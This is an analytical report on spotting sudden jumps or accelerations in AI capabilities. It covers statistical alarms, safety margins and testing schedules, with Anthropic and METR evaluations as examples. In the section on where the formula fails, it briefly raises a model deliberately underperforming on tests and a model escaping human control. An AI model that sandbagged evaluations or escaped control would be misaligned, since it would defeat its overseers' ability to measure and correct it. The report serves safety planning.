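A newer simulation suggests another physical sign, an abrupt northward shift of the Gulf Stream. Live Science's *Early warning indicator hidden within the Gulf Stream could signal the collapse* reports that the current moved 219 km north within two simulated years, 25 years before the collapse began. Van Westen doubts that the real gap would be 25 years, because the model left out global warming. These indicators resemble the component tests for AI models, because both require understanding how the change happens before choosing what to measure.

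Lakes also provide a simpler warning sign. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* cites a sediment record from a lake that switched back and forth between clear and cloudy water for years before it turned cloudy permanently. This is only loosely similar to a model occasionally succeeding at a task it usually fails, because the lake was switching between two stable states and the model may just have a low success rate.

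### Whether AI progress meets the conditions

Detecting critical slowing down requires slow drift, frequent measurement and a system that recovers from shocks. AI progress partly meets the first condition, because computation and research effort usually grow without sudden leaps. But a new training method can change conditions abruptly, which is one of the cases where Boettiger and Hastings expect no warning. A system may also tip before it reaches the threshold that the standard theory predicts if conditions change faster than it can adjust, as Lohmann (2026) explains in *Predicting tipping points*.

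Measurements of frontier models are too sparse for this kind of early warning. With a new model every three months, Calder would need four years to collect as many scores as the water-flea record contains, and ten years to match the simulated population. Its tests and training methods would change many times in that time. Data are much denser within a single training run, since a developer can test the unfinished model as often as it can afford.

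The biggest obstacle is that general AI ability has no usual level to return to. If a new method raises scores by 10 points, developers keep using it, so the next model has no tendency to fall back to the old level. The random-walk model of technological progress also has no usual level. In the recovery equation, *r* is therefore zero from the start. Autocorrelation would always be close to one and the variance would keep growing, so the alarm would always be on.

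During a training run, the loss can spike and then come back down. Nobody has shown that these recoveries slow before a dangerous ability appears, and the average loss barely changes when a model learns a rare skill. A planner should not spend money on tracking recovery speed yet, except as a small research project.

The theory may be more useful for watching the people and systems that provide safeguards. Suppose a team can review 1,000 flagged conversations a day and usually receives 800. If a surge leaves it with 1,000 extra cases, it clears them in five days. If it usually receives 950 a day, the same backlog takes 20 days to clear, and at 1,000 or more it never clears. A developer that saw recovery times lengthening would know to hire reviewers or automate some of their work before the next model brings more cases.

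### What a planner can borrow

A planner can still copy how the better studies tested their alarms. Calder could follow Boettiger and Hastings's approach by simulating many score histories, some with steady gains and others with a jump, and counting how often a proposed alarm goes off in each. This would give it a rough false-alarm rate before any money depended on the alarm.

Calder should also test its alarms on past models that did not jump. The two Firefox exploits by Opus 4.6 look like an obvious warning partly because Mythos Preview followed. A fair assessment would include every test in which a model succeeded a few times in several hundred attempts, even if the next model did little better.

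Calder retests an old model alongside each new one, as an inexpensive equivalent of the reference lake. The retest guards against the problem in the Atlantic dispute, where more frequent measurements may have created a false trend.

Frequent testing costs more, so planners should use it where someone can act on the results. A developer that can pause a training run benefits from testing the unfinished model every few days. An outside institute that sees only finished models would gain more from giving each model extra attempts and harder tasks, because retesting the same finished model every week adds little information.

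A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Pace's team had two weeks and needed only to stop adding nutrients. Calder's safeguards take nine months, so for a jump that gives only weeks of warning, it would have to prepare in advance, much like a city on a fault line. Even a pause in training works at short notice only if someone already has the authority to order it.

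## Detecting a break in the trend of AI progress

A change in Calder's rate of progress would at first add only 3 points to its score, which could also be luck. A developer that needs nine months to build safeguards can't wait a year to find out. Calder therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding when a few high scores amount to a new trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents such a rule and reports how often it gives false alarms. Anthropic has since applied a version of it to its own models.

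### Two lines and a breakpoint

The planner first builds a capability index. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the distance between the model's ability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and α controls how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model half a unit below scores 27%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of α that best reproduce all the known scores. The team fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out models with results on three or fewer. The calculation uses no dates, so any trend over time has to come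 from the scores.

Next, the planner keeps only the models that beat every earlier model. Developers also release small, cheap models, which would lower the trend line without providing information about the frontier. The drawback of this filter is that it leaves few data points.

The planner then fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

before the break: ability = *a* + *s*₁*t*

after the break: ability = *a* + *s*₁*b* + *s*₂(*t* − *b*)

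In these formulas, *t* is time, *b* is the date of the break, *a* is the starting level, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the yearly gains before and after the break. The computer tries many values of *b* and keeps the one that gives the smallest total squared error. The planner then divides *s*₂ by *s*₁. Ho and colleagues count an acceleration as detected when this ratio exceeds 2.

A high ratio may not mean a lasting acceleration, because a single step also makes the second line steeper. Calder's invented scores show this. Suppose Calder places the break at the sixth month, when its model scored 64, and fits the second line from there.

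| Slope ratio from Calder's scores (invented) | After one more model | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step in level | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Change of slope | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Smooth trend | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At first, the step looks like a much bigger acceleration than the real change of slope. The difference becomes clear only with later models, as the step's ratio falls and the slope change's ratio stays the same. A testing artefact would produce the same ratios as the step, so Calder has to retest its old models before fitting any lines.

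### How quickly the method works, and how often it is wrong

To test the method, Ho and colleagues simulated histories of AI progress in which they knew when the pace changed. In one simulation, 600 models appeared at random dates over ten years, each model was tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the pace of progress doubled in 2027. When noise was moderate and the acceleration applied to every model, the method detected a doubling within two to three months.

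Calder should expect to be slower, because it produces one model a quarter and the simulated industry produced about 15. The method also took longer when only a quarter of the models accelerated, which is closer to what happens when one company pulls ahead. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, so a planner can't assume the most dangerous breaks will be the easiest to see. Money for faster detection should therefore go to reducing noise through more benchmarks at the right difficulty, repeated runs and identical testing conditions.

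In histories with no acceleration, the method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. The rate varied from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and how long the team watched. Ho and colleagues call their rule ad hoc and recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

When run on real models, the method placed a break in April 2024, when the pace of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is about 0.55 units. The new pace was 1.95 times the old one, just below the threshold of 2, so the rule would not have raised an alarm. METR's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model can complete half the time, also grew faster in 2024. Its doubling time fell from about seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75.

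Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the view that this break was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and compared how well each predicted the results of later models. On three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, separate lines for reasoning models and other models generally predicted best. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The 2024 break was therefore both a jump and a change of slope, a combination that the two joined lines cannot represent.

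The fourth measure, built from a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. However, it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A break in a general index is therefore weak evidence about an ability such as biological design, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

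### An alternative from quality control

Ho and colleagues suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for data that arrive one at a time. Its best-known tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which factories use to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. For Calder, the calculation after each new model would be

new total = old total + latest gain − expected gain − allowance

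with the total reset to zero whenever it would turn negative. The expected gain is 2 points. The allowance stops ordinary luck from accumulating, and a common choice is half of the change the planner wants to catch. To catch a rise from 2 points to 5, Calder would set it at 1.5. In the change-of-slope case, the total would then climb to 1.5, 3 and 4.5 over three models. In the step case, it would leap to 8.5 and then fall to 7 and 5.5.

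An alarm goes off when the total passes a fixed level, which the planner can set using simulations of steady progress. This controls the risk of false alarms from checking again after every release, but the planner has to know the normal gain and its usual variation beforehand. The two-line method estimates the date of the break and the new pace from the data, so it is more useful for explaining a change the planner already suspects.

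### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is right. Calder's starting estimate was a 9.5% chance of a jump in any year, and here it can stand for the chance of a real acceleration. Suppose the method catches 90% of real accelerations within the year. (This is an assumption, because Ho and colleagues report detection times rather than a yearly detection rate.) If it also gives a false alarm in 38% of the years without one, then

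chance that an alarm is right = (0.095 × 0.90) ÷ (0.095 × 0.90 + 0.905 × 0.38) = 0.0855 ÷ 0.4294 ≈ 20%

As with rare tipping points, most alarms would be false because real accelerations are uncommon. At the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations (14%), 40% of alarms would be correct, falling to 15% at the highest rate (54%).

One alarm has therefore doubled Calder's estimate, which justifies cheap checks but not the whole safeguards programme. Calder can retest old models, look for an unusual increase in training compute, and check whether other benchmarks show the same acceleration. A second alarm from an independent method of the same quality would raise the estimate to 37%. Few methods are independent, though, because most indices share benchmarks and all of them share models. A year without an alarm is more informative, because the chance that Calder had missed an acceleration would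 then be below 2%.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic first used the two-line method in April 2026, on Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose exploit-writing had improved abruptly. Its index, the AECI, combines the results of about 300 models on hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Anthropic fitted the lines three times, each time placing the break at a different one of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

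The range is wide because so little data supports the second line. If the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it is placed one model later, at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The second calculation depends on two models announced two months apart, much like the first column of Calder's table. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which left its score uncertain, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made its lead look larger or smaller.

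Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but denied that AI had doubled the pace of its research, which its safety policy treats as a threshold. It gave four reasons:

1. Interviews with the staff involved attributed the identifiable gains to human research, done without much help from the weaker models of the time.
2. A slope ratio measures the progress that led to a model. Any help that Mythos Preview gave to its successors would show up only later.
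3. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computation to test ideas. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift.
4. Early reports of major discoveries by the model shrank when Anthropic followed them up. Some turned out to be careful execution of a method that a person had specified.

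The first reason is the most direct, and Anthropic concedes that it is also the hardest to substantiate in public. The second shows a weakness in the method, since a planner who waits for the slope to change is measuring the effect of the previous generation of tools. The third is consistent with an outside estimate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the real gain in labour productivity was nearer 1.6 times, which Todd calculates would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times.

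### A step or a new slope?

Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but its estimated score on the public ECI was close to the trend. The two results are not independent, because the public estimate was converted from Anthropic's own figures. They differ partly because the public index includes other companies' models, and Anthropic had been behind on it. Todd considered four explanations: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skill at long tasks that would keep producing gains, and AI speeding up research. He thought the first two were most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large.

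Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, which put it about five months ahead at the old pace. Nine days after announcing it, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored about 1 point above the line. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger. Opus 4.8 was also on the old line. On this reading, Anthropic made a one-off jump by training a bigger model, and the underlying pace did not change.

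The slope ratio could not distinguish a step from a change of slope, because the filter for frontier models removed the most useful evidence. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview, so they did not advance the frontier and left the ratio unchanged. To tell the two apart, a planner should fit a separate line for each model size as well as one for the frontier.

In July, Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above the old trend line. It scored 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference within the margins of error. Anthropic called the picture inconclusive and did not interpret the result as a further change of slope. If Opus models were still the smaller ones, size alone no longer explained why models scored above the old trend. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored about 162. Anthropic placed it roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview and again found no sustained doubling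 caused by AI, but acknowledged early signs of a possible acceleration. Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each report, so small differences between reports mean little.

### A break in research judgement

General indices are weak evidence of whether AI is getting better at AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of that work, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. It gave 20 models eight research problems. Each model proposed experiments, and the same separate AI programmer carried them out for every model, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same rules, and the best human attempt was the standard.

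The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computation the expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Before December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Afterwards it doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. A statistical test for a break at any date placed it on 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a multiplier of 2.3.

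A second measure from the same experiments showed no significant break. It compared only the quality of the final results, regardless of the computation used, and that quality doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models had become much quicker at reaching good results, but their best results had not begun improving correspondingly faster. The first measure predicts faster progress if a company's research is limited by a shortage of chips for experiments, but the second may be the better guide if it is limited by a shortage of new ideas.

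The problems were also easier to check than most frontier research and needed only one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models roughly halved, but with so few problems, the drop could have been due to chance. TasteVal is still useful to planners as a leading indicator because its break came about four months before Mythos Preview, although Jaffe and Sherburn found the break only in hindsight, using models released well into 2026.

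### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR conducted about 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including training records, computing power and results from unreleased models.

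METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one. METR's overall judgement, which drew on more than the index, was that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its caution that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. (RSI, recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better versions of itself.)

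METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, which weakens the idea that Anthropic had simply trained a bigger model. Its central estimate attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but METR said other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, because human discoveries could have started the acceleration and AI could have sustained it. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

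METR listed weaknesses in the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed on some points. AI companies don't pay METR for its evaluations, but they give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

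### What outsiders could not see

Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single step in April 2026 with no acceleration since, though anyone who plotted only the released models could reasonably conclude that. Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

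The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them under the names METR received. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR's report appeared in November, so the public learned what Model 2 implied for the trend about four months after it finished training. That delay is nearly half the time Calder needs to build its safeguards, and it adds to the time needed to detect a break statistically.

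Outsiders also could not check the reasoning. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The case in Anthropic's February risk report had already relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal monitoring for acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

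Publishing the cause of an acceleration could help competitors reproduce it. This is a serious concern, but it applies much less to publishing an index score and a date. A regulator could require developers to report both for every large model within a few weeks of training, whether or not the model is released, without learning how it works. Until then, an outside institute should treat the public trend as several months old and start its preparations earlier.

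### The case for S-curves

Some researchers expect any acceleration to be temporary. Progress from a new method often follows an S-curve: it starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as the method nears its limits. Ge and colleagues therefore argue against extrapolating exponential growth. The overall trend can still look smooth for years because newer methods speed up as older ones level off.

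*METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace of progress in 2026 or 2027. It calculates that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024, and attributes the faster pace to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct solutions. That expansion cannot continue once such training takes up a sizeable part of the computing budget. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may also slow if it starts to require novel ideas. None of the 540 model-written solutions they classified contained a component that was absent from the existing literature.

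No slowdown had appeared in Anthropic's results by October 2026. METR also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck for the following 12 months, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times during the assessment. The prediction for 2027 remains open. It cannot be tested with a two-line fit, because the steep part of an S-curve and a permanent increase in slope both bend the line upwards. The two can be distinguished only when the S-curve flattens.

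Calder doesn't need to settle the argument before it acts. If its models gained 5 points each for one year and then returned to 2, they would end up 12 points above the old trend, slightly more than in the step case. By the second of the faster models, the score would already have risen from 60 to the danger threshold of 70. The S-curve matters more for how long Calder should keep paying for a response, and would be a reason to prefer temporary staff and rented computing power to permanent commitments.

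### Updating the planner's rate

Calder began with a rate of one jump every ten years, taken mostly from the history of other technologies. A simple way to update it is to treat that rate as though Calder had watched for ten years and seen one jump, then add what has happened since. As an illustration, Calder counts two events in the three years from 2024 to 2026: the arrival of reasoning models and the break around Mythos Preview. The new rate is

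(1 + 2) ÷ (10 + 3) = 3/13 ≈ 0.23 a year

and the chance of at least one jump in a year is

1 − e^(−3/13) ≈ 20.6%

This is a little more than twice the earlier 9.5%. The chance over the nine months it takes to build the safeguards rises from about 7% to 16%.

The count is debatable. Calder noticed these two events because they stood out, and a period that starts in 2024 begins with one of them. Starting in 2023 would lower the rate slightly, to 3/14, or 0.21. Excluding Mythos Preview, on the grounds that it was a single company catching up, would lower it more, to 2/13, or 0.15. Giving the original estimate ten years' weight is also a choice. A planner with more faith in the historical record could double that weight, which would give 4/23, or 0.17. All of these figures are higher than the starting rate.

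The updated rate accounts for sudden jumps, but a lasting acceleration would require a separate change to the forecast. If Calder's models began to gain 4 points each instead of 2, the next three would score 64, 68 and 72, passing the danger threshold in the ninth month instead of reaching it in the fifteenth. Safeguards that Calder started today would be ready just in time, but under the original plan of waiting six months, they would be six months late.

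A higher prior also makes the next alarm more likely to be right. With a prior of 20.6% and the same error rates as before, that chance rises from 20% to 38%.

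## Setting alarm levels and test dates

Calder now estimates that sudden jumps happen 0.23 times a year, and it has a rule for detecting a change in slope. It still has to decide what score on its dangerous-capability test should set off an alarm and how often to run the test. These choices affect each other because a developer that tests less often has to act at a lower score.

### The safety margin

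Suppose a model scores just below the alarm level. Its developer does nothing, and the models keep improving until the next test finally sets off the alarm. The developer then starts building safeguards, and the models improve further in the meantime. The safety margin has to be wide enough for all of this growth, with something added for surprises:

safety margin = fastest plausible growth × (test interval + lead time) + jump allowance + elicitation gap + measurement error

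Anthropic's AECI supplies realistic growth rates, although Anthropic describes its danger thresholds in words, not AECI scores. A developer much better prepared than Calder might test every 2.5 months and be able to put safeguards in place in three months, so its growth term would cover 5.5 months. Anthropic's two-line fits around Claude Mythos Preview gave an earlier pace of 15.7 points a year and a later pace of up to 67.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the recent pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval that reaches 2.8.

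| Assumption | Growth in 5.5 months | Jump allowance | Margin in AECI points | Same margin in months of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Earlier pace plus a step like Mythos Preview's | 7.2 | 5.8 | 13.0 | 10 |
| METR's central estimate | 13.7 | 0 | 13.7 | 10 |
| Top of METR's interval | 20.1 | 0 | 20.1 | 15 |
| Steepest two-line fit | 30.9 | 0 | 30.9 | 24 |

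Planning for the steepest fit requires a margin of about 31 points, or two years of ordinary progress, and that fit rests on two models. Its row has no separate jump allowance because the 67.4 figure already includes Mythos Preview's step. The second and third rows treat the recent scores differently, one as a step and the other as a change of slope, but require almost the same margin. A developer can therefore set its alarm before it knows which explanation is right. If it accepts METR's pace and also wants protection against another step of 5.8 points, it needs a margin of 19.5 points.

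At a rate of 0.23 a year, the chance of at least one jump in 5.5 months is about 10%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5%. Allowing for one jump removes most of the risk if jumps are independent and the next is no bigger than the last. The assumption about size is weaker, because Mythos Preview's step on the general index was modest but success on the Firefox exploits rose from about 0.5% to 72%. A developer should base its jump allowance on past scores from the dangerous-capability test itself, if there are enough of them.

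The table does not include measurement error. On the public index, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1 with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, and the interval for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extends 2.7 points above its score. If the AECI is about as precise, measurement error adds 1.5 to 3 points. Repeated runs can reduce this error but not the elicitation gap, because every run under the same conditions understates the model's capabilities in the same way.

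Small measurement errors matter when a score is close to a threshold. Anterola and colleagues describe Anthropic's biology trials, in which help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores on laboratory protocols by 1.82 and help from Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just under the preset threshold of 2. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so nobody could be sure that the true figure for Opus 4.5 was below 2. Even a small allowance for measurement error would have set off an alarm for Opus 4.5.

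Calder's margin is wider because its safeguards have a lead time of nine months. Adding the three-month test interval makes a full year, in which its score grows by 8 points. Growth alone therefore puts the alarm level at 62, which the next model should reach. Allowing for a jump worth six months of progress (4 extra points) lowers the alarm level to 58, and allowing instead for a step of the size in Calder's first scenario (10 extra points) lowers it to 52. Calder's models have already passed both of these lower levels. Testing every 2.5 months instead of every three would narrow the margin by only a third of a point, while cutting the lead time from nine months to three would narrow it by 4 points.

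### What a false alarm costs

If progress continues at its old pace, a wide margin makes the developer pay for safeguards too early. Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards cost $5 million a month to run. With the 7.2-point margin, the developer with the three-month lead time would start them up to 2.5 months too soon, at a cost of about $13 million. The figures rise to seven months and $35 million with a 13-point margin, and to more than 20 months and $103 million with a 31-point margin.

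Choosing the 31-point margin over the 13-point one therefore wastes about $68 million if the fast growth never comes. A developer that puts the chance of such growth at 5% should choose the larger margin only if late safeguards would cost it more than about $1.3 billion.

A developer could reduce the waste by setting two alarm levels. At 31 points below the danger threshold, it could retest old models and design the safeguards, and at 13 points below, it could start building them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a similar early checkpoint for AI research ability. Once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would begin testing for the full danger threshold and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly so. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*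 (2026) suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible for automated research, but does not set any.

### How often to test

Let *T* be the time between tests in years and *c* the cost of each round, so that testing costs *c*/*T* a year. Jumps arrive at a rate *r*. Since a jump is equally likely to come at any point between two tests, it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 on average. If undetected exposure costs *D* for each year it lasts, then

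yearly cost = *c*/*T* + *rDT*/2

The first term falls as tests get further apart and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel out, at *c*/*T*² = *rD*/2, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rD*))

Suppose a round of testing costs Calder $0.5 million and undetected exposure costs $100 million a year. With *r* at 0.23, the best interval between rounds is √(1/23) years, or about 2.5 months.

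| Time between tests | Testing per year | Expected exposure per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $6.0 million | $1.0 million | $7.0 million |
| 2.5 months | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| 3 months | $2.0 million | $2.9 million | $4.9 million |
| 6 months | $1.0 million | $5.8 million | $6.8 million |
| 12 months | $0.5 million | $11.5 million | $12.0 million |

The cost hardly changes near the minimum, so Calder can keep testing each new model every three months for about $0.1 million a year more than the best schedule. Because the formula takes a square root, errors in its inputs also change the best interval fairly little. With the original jump rate of 0.1 a year, the interval would be 3.8 months.

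*D* is the hardest number to estimate, partly because it depends on whose losses the planner counts. Anterola and colleagues estimate that publicly available AI adds about $68 billion a year in worldwide harm from cyberattacks alone. Their inputs are illustrative, and the estimate excludes AI's help to defenders. If that were the exposure from one missed jump, the formula would give Calder a test interval of three days. A developer that counts only its own losses will test much less often than a regulator would want, which is one argument for legal minimums.

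Detection ends the exposure only if the developer then withdraws the model. If Calder kept the model in use during the nine months it spent building safeguards, the expected yearly cost would rise by about $17 million, no matter how often Calder tested.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily until someone notices the jump. But some harm is immediate and irreversible, such as the theft of a model's files or a model escaping human control on its first day of use. Scheduled tests can't reduce that harm, because it happens before the next test. To guard against it, the planner has to test the model before anyone uses it and keep a safety margin wide enough that safeguards are already working when a jump happens.

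The formula also assumes that every test catches every jump. If each test catches a jump with probability *q*, the average delay grows from *T*/2 to *T* × (1/*q* − 1/2), because each miss adds another full interval. At 50% detection, the best interval for Calder falls from 2.5 months to 1.4. This adjustment works only if the misses are independent. A model that deliberately underperforms will pass the same test again next month, so the money should go towards a better test. False alarms lengthen the best interval. If one round in ten causes a false alarm that costs $5 million to investigate, the real cost of a round is $1 million and the best interval rises from 2.5 months to 3.5.

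Better tests can reveal a jump sooner than more frequent tests. A jump goes unnoticed for 4.5 months on average with quarterly tests that catch half of all jumps, but for 3.7 months with half-yearly tests that catch 90%. Anthropic faced this trade-off under its first policy, which required tests every three months. The company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) records that one round finished three days late because staff were improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months, partly because the shorter one had left teams too little time to improve their methods.

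Finally, most jumps come with a new model, a larger training run or a new method, rather than at random times. A test on a fixed schedule may fall the day before a run finishes and find nothing, and the next may come weeks after staff start using the model. The main exception is a jump from better use of a finished model, which can happen at any time.

### Triggers based on effective compute

One alternative is to test after a fixed amount of progress. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, which could mean a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic defined a fourfold increase as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what four times the training computation would have brought.

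This kind of trigger makes testing more frequent when progress speeds up. Version 3.4 gives an example in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a trigger set at a fourfold increase fires every 7.6 months. If the pace doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the trigger fires every 3.8 months. Under a calendar rule, the interval would stay the same and the models would improve twice as much between tests.

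Effective compute is a weak trigger on its own because it is hard to measure after pretraining. Anthropic had no metric for gains from fine-tuning, prompting and better tools, so it added a second trigger that fired after six months' worth of such improvements. Reasoning training, which falls under the second trigger, has shown that a model can improve a lot without setting off the first. Planners need both triggers and should also test whenever they adopt a new training method.

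Anthropic's first policy also set its safety margin in effective compute, with a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger threshold. At ninefold growth a year, sixfold is about ten months of progress, close to the 13-point margin in AECI terms. But Anthropic found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. In October 2024 it replaced the number with informal forecasts of how much the results would improve with further training and better elicitation. It considered the risk minimal then because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

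The difficulty Anthropic described is real, but planners who set no number still have a margin without knowing its size. A rough figure with its assumptions written down is easier to correct after a surprise.

### Screening before deep evaluation

The $0.5 million that Calder spends on each round can be an average. Suppose a screening test costs $0.1 million, and one screening in five sets off the alarm and leads to a deep evaluation costing $2 million. The average cost per round is then 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = $0.5 million. If Calder ran a deep evaluation every time, the best interval would be about five months, twice as long as with screening.

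Lowering the screening test's alarm level catches more dangerous models but sends more harmless ones to deep evaluation, which is expensive. If two in five screenings led to a deep evaluation, the average cost would rise to $0.9 million. If screening catches 90% of dangerous models and deep evaluation catches 90% of those it receives, the two together catch only 81%. Calder can estimate how much its screening misses by occasionally running a deep evaluation on a model that passed.

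Several developers already test models in two stages. In the policies that METR compared in December 2025, Microsoft screens models during pretraining, after it and before deployment, and assesses any with frontier abilities in more depth. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes a model safe if it scores below an outside model that evaluators have already cleared. This rule saves money, but a model can score lower overall and still be better at one dangerous task.

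Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to act as though a model had passed a danger threshold unless the comprehensive assessment could show that it was far enough below. On this basis, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having passed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons in May 2025. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology without definitive evidence. This approach accounts for the test's uncertainty in the decision, but it becomes more burdensome as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had passed its lower threshold for automated research.

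### Current rules on timing

Anthropic's current policy has no effective-compute trigger. Since its rewrite in February 2026, the policy has mainly required the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also produce a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed.

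The table compares this with other rules. METR's comparison is the source for the entries on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the South Korean company Naver, the European Union's Code of Practice and California's law on frontier AI.

| Rule | Events that require an assessment or report | Regular schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Version 3.4 | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a riskier model in internal use | Risk report every 3–6 months |
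| OpenAI, Version 2 | Every frontier model planned for release, major internal agents, and significant changes in how people can use a model | None specified |
| Google DeepMind, Version 3.0 | First release of a frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance | None specified |
| Microsoft | Stages of training, and deployment | Screening at least every 6 months |
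| Naver | A sixfold increase in performance | Every 3 months |
| EU Code of Practice | Release, and any time the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined | Updated report at least every 6 months for the most capable models |
| California | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Summary of risks from internal use every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule |

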